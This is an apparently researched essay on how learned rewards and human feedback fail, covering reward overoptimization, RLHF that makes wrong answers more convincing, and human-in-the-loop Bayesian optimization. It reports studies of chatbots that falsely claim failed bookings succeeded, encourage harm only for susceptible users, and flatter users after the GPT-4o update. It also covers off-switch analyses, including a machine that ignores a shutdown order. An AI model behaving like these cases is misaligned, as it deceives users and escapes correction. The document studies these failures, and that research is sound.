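Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search relies too heavily on a learned reward. They used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true value. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the large model, then searched for replies that the smaller models scored highly, using reinforcement learning or generating up to 60,000 replies and keeping the top-scoring one. As the search intensified, the large model's score first rose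 and then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

For the method of keeping the best of n replies, they found that the true score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d measures how far selection moves the replies from the language model's usual output, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 replies, the whole gain would be lost at about five million according to the formula, so the decline is slow for this method.

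None of the labels in this experiment were wrong, because the large model always picked the reply it scored higher. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced the decline, as the first table shows.

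Human mistakes would add to this problem, but Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave them out. They mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They also recommend collecting fresh labels during training so that the reward model can learn about the new kinds of replies. This would not have helped with the robot hand if the people giving those labels were fooled in the same way.

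In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found overoptimization also in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When they used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality, the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

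Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a search should go for a given amount of data. Their rule is that the divergence from the original model should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the best-of-n method, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify choosing among roughly ten times as many replies. In their experiments, they found the best stopping point using the true scores, which a developer with only human labels cannot see.

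Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the original model gives a certain reply once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that reply by 10,000 points. If training makes the reply a thousand times as common, the average reward rises by about 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.006. Choosing the best of 100 replies, by comparison, gives a divergence of 3.6. The penalty therefore hardly discourages the change, although the replies are no better. According to the paper, the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and limiting the size of the reward prevents the problem.

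### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a search can also exploit the mistakes of real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. RLHF raised the share of outputs that people accepted as correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

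| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these settings, 58.5% of people's verdicts after training were wrong. Since only about half of the answers were correct, people must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This negative covariance between acceptance and correctness makes selection worse than a random pick.

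The training reward for programs depended on two simple tests because the researchers had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in that paper's training code. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only score an argument on how good it sounded. True value therefore had almost no influence on judged value, and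 the search could select for little except persuasiveness.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In a rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. The shortened stories therefore explain most of the failure to improve, but the fall may also have depended on the older model or the prompt.

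Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with people, so it is unclear whether the corrected training would still produce more convincing wrong answers. They examined the programming task less closely, but found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They accept that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead people. Their only objection is to using this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is in practice.

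The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about the narrower case where neither the language model nor the reward model has the facts. In that case, training can make the arguments more persuasive without making the answers more accurate, and people with three minutes to check the answers often accept them.

### Learning from users' thumbs

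Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which give developers free feedback from the people the system is meant to serve. But these users may know less than paid annotators about whether an answer is right, and they may have more reason to like a flattering one.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on user ratings of its replies, with language models playing the users. The chatbot had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all situations.

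In one test, users asked a chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it also questioned whether the trip was a good idea. The false claims could fool even users who weren't gullible, because no user could see that the tool had failed.

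In another test, all users at first rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, and it learned to encourage them. The researchers then made most users prefer honest advice. Even when only 2% still rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from the conversation and encourage them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

Averages can hide this kind of harm. If selection makes the result 1.8 units better for 98% of users and 1.8 units worse for the other 2%, the average improvement is still 1.7. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxic language often missed the problem. Filtering the training data with AI judges helped in some of their experiments, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

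The researchers invented the susceptible users for the simulation and described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to identify such users during training if the signs are clear. It doesn't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice or how easily a chatbot could identify them.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Research had already linked RLHF to sycophancy when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

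OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably contributed to this because it can favour agreeable replies.

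A signal that is right more often than wrong can therefore still do harm when it replaces part of a better one. In the selection formula, such a signal covaries positively with true value across ordinary replies. But if the other rewards already rule out most bad replies, extra weight on this signal may mainly select among fairly good ones, where the more agreeable reply is not necessarily better.

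OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But those tests also relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between replies and usage patterns. If users overrate flattery, the same mistake raises both the training reward and the test result, so the test can't reveal it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose judgement didn't come from this user data, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release checks also included no specific test for sycophancy.

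The incident is good evidence that a system can please users in a test and still serve them badly. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings were the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret a pleasant answer, but not when they keep enjoying the flattery. It could also create a new problem, because a system rewarded for future satisfaction can benefit from changing what satisfies people.

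### Changing the preference itself

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) presents a mathematical framework for people whose preferences change, partly because of what a system does. An event's value can then depend on which of a person's preferences the system uses to judge it.

Suppose someone rates muted photographs 6 out of 10 and vivid ones 4, but would rate vivid ones 9 after seeing them for several months. A program that maximizes future ratings would show vivid photographs until the person's taste changes. A program that always follows the person's original taste would avoid changing it, but would also never help a beginner develop a taste for unfamiliar photographs, even if the beginner would be glad of it later.

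Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what such a system should aim for and found that each could either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. The problem is partly ethical, since more accurate feedback would not settle whether the earlier or the later taste should count.

A program has little opportunity to plan such a change during a short photo session. Expected improvement looks only one round ahead and treats the person's taste as fixed, so it assigns no value to changing it. The first pictures the program shows could still influence that taste by accident. A chatbot that someone uses every day has much more time, and its developer can retrain it on the results.

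How much a system could gain from influencing people depends on how easily they change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

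The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect of the open conversation was 0.36. If the three groups were equally large, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about 0.09, so the covert effect could have been zero. Even at the top of that range, it would be only about a third of the open effect. This is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot can't easily change established opinions by slipping arguments into everyday conversations.

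Open persuasion is more powerful, but much of its effect may fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but the effect had fallen to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer detectable.

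In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. If it had, he would expect to see it in use, since political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to such models. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, because a one-point shift would be hard to detect among everything else that influences public opinion.

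These results suggest a chatbot is less likely to change its users' political views without their noticing, but they do not rule out influence on weaker preferences. The covert chatbot argued against an opinion that people already held, whereas someone trying a photo program for the first time may have no settled taste. Sycophancy only requires people to reward a chatbot for telling them what they already believe, so it can occur without changing anyone's mind.

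## When bad advice can be kept from harming the search

In laboratory and engineering work, the program can often measure the result itself. An engineer may suggest which reactor design to simulate next, and the simulation then shows how well that design works. Bad advice can waste a trial, but the result also shows that the advice was bad, so the program can learn to rely less on the engineer.

### How good the expert has to be

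Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, tested how accurate an expert must be to help. In each round, their program finds the setting that ordinary Bayesian optimization would test next. It adds three alternatives that also score well but differ clearly from one another. The expert picks one of the four, and the program tests it.

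The simulated experts knew the true value of every option and picked the best one at a fixed rate. On two-dimensional problems without measurement noise, they had to pick it 75% of the time to beat the machine working alone. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the function's range, 25% was enough to match the machine, the same rate as picking randomly among four options. At 10% noise, random picking did better than the machine.

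Without noise, the machine's model of a simple function soon becomes accurate, so an expert who overrules it has to be right most of the time to help. Noise makes the model's top choice less reliable, so overruling it does less harm. Random picks also make the search explore more, which Savage and del Rio Chanona think helps on some problems. All four options on the list already scored well, so picking one of them at random is much better than picking a random setting.

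The thresholds should be treated with some caution. The paper defines a 25% expert as one who picks the best option 25% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Because random picks are sometimes right, this expert would choose the best option 44% of the time, and a 75% expert would do so 81% of the time. If the simulations followed this definition, the "random" expert did considerably better than chance. The simulated experts also judged options by their true values, so noise never affected their judgments.

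The threshold depends on the optimizer as well as the expert. On the Ackley function, which has many local peaks, picking at random worked better than the optimizer even without noise. Savage and del Rio Chanona suspect that the model was too smooth for this function. But an adviser who always picked the worst option generally slowed the search, and slightly more so when there were more options.

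Six chemical engineering students also tried the system. One picked a design they expected to fail, because the program kept proposing it and would only stop once it had measured the result. This choice would count as a mistake in an accuracy rate, although it was reasonable. On the reactor task, the students' lead over the machine shrank as the search went on. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a similar result by Kanarik and colleagues, in which experts helped early in the search but the algorithm alone was more efficient later.

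### Advice that fades

If people help mainly at the start, a program can reduce their influence over time. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) took this approach with CoExBO, which they presented in *Looping in the Human* and tested on lithium-ion battery design. It has a no-harm guarantee, a proof that bad advice cannot make the search worse in the long run than it would be without advice. Even if the adviser is deliberately destructive, the method eventually behaves like ordinary Bayesian optimization.

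CoExBO fits one model to the measurements and another to the expert's comparisons of possible settings. It then averages the two predictions. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, use the same rule in a method called HL-MBO. The weight of the expert's model in round t works out as

w = 1 / (1 + r + γt²)

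Here r is the variance of the expert's model divided by that of the measurement model, so advice counts for less when it is uncertain. The term γt² grows every round, whatever the quality of the advice. With γ = 0.1, the value Luna Gutierrez and colleagues used, and two equally uncertain models, the weight falls as follows:

| Round | Weight of the expert's model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 4 | 28% |
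| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 2% |

In each round, HL-MBO shows the expert two candidates, one chosen from the measurements alone and one chosen with the combined model. As the weight approaches zero, the two candidates become the same, so the expert's choice between them stops mattering.

The method's main test was a simulated fusion experiment in which a laser compresses a fuel pellet. Real facilities can fire about ten shots in a day, so the program was limited to ten. With physicists advising it, HL-MBO found the best setting after four shots, while the other methods needed nine. In the example above, the expert's model would have had a weight of 28 to 48% during those four shots. Good advice therefore helps in the same early rounds in which the method limits bad advice the least.

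Luna Gutierrez and colleagues state that they mean "no-harm" only asymptotically, as the number of trials grows without limit. Such a proof does not rule out wasting all ten shots of the day.

HL-MBO's results in simulations with poor advice are encouraging, but the tests were fairly mild. When the simulated expert compared settings only within the worst region, HL-MBO still beat CoExBO and matched a method without human advice on most tasks. Another test lowered the accuracy of the comparisons to 50%, the same as random guessing. Neither test seems to have included an expert whose comparisons were wrong more often than right.

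### Limiting the number of wasted trials

A program can also cap the number of trials it gives to the adviser. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) does this for advice from a language model. Its proofs assume nothing about the quality of the advice, so they would apply equally to advice from a person.

The proofs concern regret, the value lost by testing options worse than the best one, summed over all trials. If this sum grows more slowly than the number of trials, the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. Because a single bad trial can lose only a limited amount, the program can follow bad advice in some trials without preventing this, as long as their number grows no faster than the square root of the total.

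In one version, the program decides at random whether to follow the adviser, and the chance of ignoring the advice in round t is t²/T, where T is the total number of trials. Once this chance reaches 100%, the program decides alone. With 20 trials, the adviser has a 95% chance of deciding the first, then 80%, 55% and 20%, and has no influence from the fifth trial on. The adviser therefore decides 2.5 trials on average, one eighth of the total. With 100 trials, the average is about six, and with 10,000 it is about 66.

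For someone with 20 trials, this count is more useful than the theorem. The adviser chooses only two or three of the 20, so worthless advice wastes only those trials, but good advice also has few chances to help.

*BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023) gives the person much more influence. The person and the machine each choose one experiment per round, and both see all the results. If the person's choices are useless, the machine still converges at the same rate, up to a constant factor. But each round uses two experiments instead of one, so the machine chooses only ten out of 20. The method also makes the machine explore more than usual, to compensate for experts who stay close to what they know. That could be a poor strategy if the person is choosing at random.

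In a demonstration with a single expert on spacecraft shields, the machine also influenced the expert. The expert seemed to ignore the machine's designs for the first eight rounds, then started to borrow from them and arrived at the best shield of the experiment.

### Advice that has to be justified

Chang and colleagues also propose a rule that judges each suggestion separately. The program scores every setting by its predicted value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and rejects a suggested setting that scores too far below its own choice. The allowed gap is the initial tolerance divided by the round number, so the rule becomes stricter over time.

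Suppose the machine's choice scores 10, the suggested setting scores 9.5, and the initial tolerance is 2. The program accepts the advice in round three, when the tolerance is 0.67, because the gap between the scores is only 0.5. By round five the tolerance has fallen to 0.4, so the program rejects the same advice. The guarantee holds because the tolerances add up slowly enough.

This rule offers little protection at the start. Before the first measurement, the model gives all settings the same score, so the rule accepts any advice. After a few measurements, the rule still cannot separate good advice from bad in regions far from the tested settings, though the machine's own choice there is not much better than a guess either. Later, the rule can reject good advice if the model is wrong and the expert knows better.

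In a stress test, Chang and colleagues replaced the advice with random settings on problems with six to eight parameters. Their methods stayed competitive, and the rule that rejects advice was the most cautious of them. But random advice is easier to handle than advice that consistently points in the wrong direction.

Limiting advice can also save the expert's time. In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) have the expert accept or reject the program's proposals. They prove that the number of these judgements grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the program gradually runs more of the search without the expert.

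### Two options and a fixed trust

Some programs never reduce their trust in the advice. HapBO, which Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) describe in *HAPBO*, turns a written belief from an expert or a language model into a rating π(x) between 0 and 1 for every setting. It then multiplies the score of each setting by

M(x) = 1 − α + απ(x)

The trust level α stays fixed during the search and is at most 0.9, so the worst possible rating can lower a setting's score by at most a factor of ten. The program therefore never rules out any setting completely.

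Giroux and colleagues prove with a simple example that this can still harm the search. Suppose option a has a true value of 1 and option b has a true value of 0.8. The adviser gives a rating of 0 to a and 1 to b, and α is 0.5. Once the program has measured both options well, a gets a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and b gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the program keeps testing b. The bonus for uncertainty makes it return to a occasionally, but less and less often. Nearly every trial loses 0.2, which adds up to almost 200 after 1,000 trials. More data does not help, because the program has already measured a as better and still multiplies its score by 0.5.

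If α instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the extra regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. In the example, a would overtake b once α fell below 0.2.

Giroux and colleagues point out that even with fixed trust, the program must eventually try a. In a laboratory this may be enough, because only the best result matters. It is not enough when every trial affects someone, such as a patient receiving a treatment. But "eventually" can also be a very long time. With a standard formula for the uncertainty bonus and a measurement noise of 0.1, the first test of a comes at these points:

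| Trust in the bad advice (α) | First test of the better option |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | trial 2 |
| 0.8 | about trial 25 |
| 0.9 | after about 1.6 million trials |

With a budget of 20, the program would find the better option only at the lowest of these trust levels.

The result also depends on the acquisition function. HapBO normally uses expected improvement, which is zero for an option it has already measured exactly. Without noise, HapBO would therefore test b once and then move on to a, even with α at 0.9.

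For expected improvement without noise, Giroux and colleagues prove that bad advice raises the upper limit on the remaining gap to the best option by at most a factor of ten. However, this limit falls slowly as trials are added. With two parameters, it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so offsetting a tenfold increase takes about 100 times as many trials. With five parameters, it takes about 100,000 times as many.

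Actual losses can be much smaller than these worst-case limits. When Giroux and colleagues gave HapBO adversarial descriptions of 40 machine-learning tasks, it performed worse at first but then largely recovered. They acknowledge that misleading advice can still make it perform worse than ordinary Bayesian optimization when few evaluations are allowed.

### Learning which sources to trust

A fixed schedule reduces the influence of good and bad advisers alike. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) presents FICBO, which instead uses a neural network trained to estimate how far to trust a source. The network is trained on many artificial problems, each with a source that may be accurate, noisy, biased or irrelevant. On a new problem, it receives the source's rating of every candidate and compares these ratings with the measured results.

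One test was to find an aircraft wing section with a high ratio of lift to drag. In one version, the source was a less accurate simulation of that same ratio. In another, it reported only lift. Designs with very high lift often have so much drag that the ratio is poor, so this source is partly right and misleading near the top. The table shows the shortfall of the best design found so far, added up over 30 rounds, so lower is better:

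| Method | Source: rough simulation | Source: lift only |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the source | 0.02 | 24.2 |
| Pick at random | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Reduce trust on a fixed schedule | about 0.1 | about 8 |
| FICBO (two versions) | 0.01 to 0.02 | 3.6 to 4.3 |

Following the lift-only source was about twice as bad as picking at random. FICBO made almost full use of the good source and stopped following the misleading one within a few rounds. This is a clear advantage over the fixed schedule, because 30 rounds is close to a realistic budget.

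What the network learns depends on the sources it is trained on. When Blumer and colleagues trained a version on sources that were too reliable, it scored 24.6 with the lift-only source, no better than following that source blindly.

Feedback that varies smoothly but ranks the options wrongly remains hard to guard against. Blumer and colleagues tested this with Branin, a standard test function, using a distorted copy of it as the source. Mild distortion did little harm, but strong distortion led methods that relied heavily on the source to search the wrong regions. One likely reason is that a smooth distortion can match the measurements in the area tested so far and still point away from the best option, whereas random errors soon show up as scatter between the ratings and the measurements.

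Human bias could easily take this form. An engineer who overrates familiar designs may rank those designs correctly against each other but still steer the search away from a better type. FICBO has not yet been tested with such a person. All the sources in these tests were computer programs whose ratings stayed fixed throughout the search, and the problems had at most three parameters.

### Without a measurement

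Each of these methods needs a result that does not depend on the adviser. For example, CoExBO, the method from Adachi and colleagues, estimates after every trial how likely it is that the expert chose correctly. It can calculate this only because it has measured the outcome. The photo program has no such measurement, since its only data are the person's clicks.

If the photo program reduced the weight of the clicks over time, its model would return to its starting point, where all pictures are rated equally, because the program has no other evidence to use. If it required each new answer to be justified, it could only check that answer against earlier ones. This would catch some slips, but it would also protect a mistaken first impression and reject the answers of someone who had changed their mind. A learner like FICBO could detect that the answers contradict each other, but not which of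 them are correct. Splitting the trials as in BO-Muse would not help either, because the person would still have to judge the pictures that the machine chose.

In a partly measurable task such as summarizing, a program could discount a person's advice on length or missing facts, but not their view of whether the summary reads well.

Engineering has a similar problem, because the measured objective may leave something out. The framework for bioprocess development lists safety, regulation and ease of manufacture among the concerns that experts know about but find hard to write into a formula. If an engineer steers the search away from a dangerous setting with a high yield, any of these programs would treat that as bad advice. The no-harm guarantee covers only the yield, so a program that follows it could gradually learn to ignore the warning. For such concerns, the engineer needs a veto that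 stays in force throughout the search.

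## Whether the loop does better than its alternatives

A veto only helps if the person who holds it can tell dangerous settings from safe ones. Otherwise it may block good decisions and let bad ones through. The same problem arises whenever a program can either make a decision or refer it to a person, and a simple model shows how accurate that person has to be.

### How accurate the person has to be

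Suppose a program is considering an action that is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The probability that it is good is q. The program can act, do nothing, or let a person decide who judges correctly with probability p. Acting is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the program asks, the person approves a good action with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so asking is worth

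qp − (1 − q)(1 − p) = p + q − 1

Asking is therefore the best option only if p is larger than both q and 1 − q. If q is 0.7, acting alone is worth 0.4. Asking a person who is right 80% of the time raises this to 0.5, but asking one who is right 65% of the time lowers it to 0.35, even though that person judges better than chance.

The requirement is easiest to meet when q is 0.5, because anyone who judges better than chance then helps, and harder to meet when most of the program's proposals are bad. If only one in ten is good, a person who is right 80% of the time approves 8 good and 18 bad proposals out of 100, so doing nothing would be better. This could happen to someone whose photograph was fine to begin with.

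The comparison also depends on how much a bad action loses. Suppose q is still 0.7, but a bad action loses 3. Acting alone now loses 0.2 on average, while asking the person who is right 65% of the time gains 0.14. If a bad action loses 10, doing nothing is best unless the person is right more than 81% of the time.

In all these cases the person's answer is final. A program that knew p and q could treat the answer as evidence instead. In the original example, a "no" from the person who is right 65% of the time lowers the probability that the action is good from 70% to 56%, so the program should still act, and asking once neither helps nor hurts. If the program asks three times and drops the action only when all three answers are "no", the value rises from 0.4 to 0.45, provided that the errors are independent. Whether a gain of 0.05 justifies three questions depends on how much the person minds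 answering them.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a more general version of this decision. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, so that a person can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much the action is worth to them. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities much like p and q.

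If the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person will stop the action exactly when it is bad.

The paper's extreme example of human error is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. For less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic formula from preference learning, so the person mostly errs when little is at stake. The table applies their model to a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean 0.5. The noise level is λ in the logistic formula.

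| Person's noise level | Value of asking, robot's uncertainty 1 | Value of asking, robot's uncertainty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never errs) | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Acting alone is worth 0.5 in both columns. A person with noise level 1 therefore adds nothing for the more certain robot but nearly doubles the value for the less certain one. A completely certain robot gains nothing by asking anyone, and does worse if it asks someone who makes mistakes.

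A designer could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the program misjudges itself

These rules assume that the program accurately estimates q, the quality of its own judgement. If it estimates q at 0.9 when the true value is 0.7, it will not consult a person who is right 80% of the time, and will get 0.4 instead of 0.5.

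*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where the loss is much larger. A machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's reward function, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The machine then takes the risky action whatever the person advises, even if told to shut down. Overall, the −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in all the other cases.

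An off switch that the machine has to obey solves the problem in this example, unless the machine can find a way around it. Carey chose the numbers to show that such a failure is possible, so they don't show how likely it is. The example is still a good reason not to let the program's confidence alone determine when it asks.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared robots that follow every order with robots that use the orders to infer what the person wants. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, inference does better. But in the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first and check whether its model can account for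 the orders. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this reduced the damage from missing features.

A photo program could run a similar check by comparing its predictions with the person's clicks. But Milli and colleagues assumed that the person's mistakes were random. A model that fits the clicks may still be wrong if the clicks share a bias.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects the off-switch game to choice feedback. The machine uses a Gaussian process to learn a person's utility from noisy comparisons, then decides whether to replace the current option with a new one, keep it, or ask the person. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a version that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never asked. Versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and calculating that uncertainty more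 accurately made little difference.

This is a strong argument for keeping track of uncertainty, but Benavoli and colleagues also assume that errors are random and that their size is known. In a real loop, the program's confidence is based on earlier answers from the same person it would ask. If a dim screen has led someone to choose photographs that are too warm, the program will propose another warm one with high confidence, and the person will approve it. A person who approves every proposal is right as often as the proposals are good, so p equals q and asking gains nothing.

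Letting people decide can also be worse than accepting every answer. In the flawed experiment on RLHF and misleading answers, 58.5% of people's verdicts on stories were wrong after training in one setting, and about half of the answers were correct. By the formula, letting these people decide is worth about −0.1, while accepting every answer is worth about 0. p therefore depends on what the program proposes, so a designer can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

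### Designers with and without an optimizer

Comparisons with real people depend heavily on the baseline. In the virtual-hand study by Chan and colleagues, the baseline was a novice designer with four sliders, who could try any setting immediately and had up to an hour. The optimizer group had to test 40 designs, touching 36 targets with each. The first ten designs were random, and the optimizer chose the rest. At the end, this group picked three designs from those with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

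| Average result | Sliders | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot when touching a target | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time to touch a target | 1.12 s | 1.19 s |
| Time spent on the design | 52 min | 78 min |

The difference in overshoot was significant, but the difference in touching time was not. If there were no real difference in touching time, the chance of seeing one at least this large would be about 7%, calculated from the averages and their spread. The optimizer's designs may therefore be slightly slower, though more accurate. But on the scales that Chan and colleagues used to combine the two goals, the gain in accuracy is about seven times the loss in speed, so the optimizer's designs were better unless speed matters far more than accuracy.

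The group using the optimizer also spent 50% more time on the task. Some designers with sliders said they got stuck or spent most of their time fine-tuning, so another 26 minutes might not have helped them much, but the study did not test this. A comparison with equal time would be fairer.

Practice may also explain part of the difference. The optimizer's group touched 1,440 targets during the formal tests, while the group with sliders touched about 450. The slider group also touched targets while informally trying out about 260 designs, so the real gap is unknown. Because the participants tested the final designs themselves, the group with more practice could have scored better even with the same design.

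The group using the optimizer felt less ownership of the result as well as less control, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or confidence. One participant knew which parameter to reduce but had no way to tell the optimizer. Another wanted to skip designs that clearly wouldn't work. The loss of control may therefore have wasted useful knowledge as well as being unpleasant. Chan and colleagues suggest letting the optimizer make recommendations in the background while the designer keeps control of the sliders.

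The optimizer learned from measured speed and overshoot, so people's preferences mattered only when they picked the final designs. If it had learned from unreliable choices instead, its advantage over sliders would probably have been smaller, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Customization or practice?

Practice is an even bigger problem in exoskeleton studies, because wearers need a long time to learn to walk with the device. Park and Collins cite earlier research in which wearer and device took about 330 minutes to settle. If settling means completing 95% of the adaptation, and adaptation follows a simple exponential curve, the wearer completes about 42% of it in the first hour. An hour of tuning would then seem to improve the device even if every setting were equally good.

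Suppose walking takes a wearer 100 units of energy with the motors off, 95 with a standard setting on the first day, 80 with the same setting after training, and 72 with a customized setting after training. If we compared the first day with the last, the loop would seem to save 23 units, but training accounts for 15 of them and customization for only 8. The right baseline for the loop is the standard setting after the same amount of training.

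Poggensee and Collins ran an experiment of this kind with ankle exoskeletons in 2021. They found that training and customization both saved energy, but training contributed more. In a before-and-after comparison, much of the improvement credited to the loop could therefore come from learning that would have happened anyway. The variety of settings a loop tries may also affect how well people learn, so training and customization are not completely separate.

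The exoskeleton can learn either from energy use or from the wearer's preferences. Measuring energy use avoids the wearer's mistakes, but the wearer may care more about comfort or stability. Asking the wearer to compare settings can take such concerns into account without anyone having to list them. But as Park and Collins point out, these comparisons don't reveal why the wearer preferred a setting, so a new device usually requires new trials.

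Adaptation could bias these comparisons as well. In Park and Collins's method, the wearer compares each new setting with the previous one. Someone who is still learning to walk with the device may find the new setting easier just because it came later. Repeating some comparisons in the opposite order would show whether this happens, but each repetition adds a few minutes of walking.

A long search also exposes people to poor designs and forces them to readjust each time the interface changes, as Liao and colleagues point out. A standard setting avoids both problems, so a customized one has to be better by enough to make up for them, especially if the person will use the device only a few times.

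### When people and AI decide together

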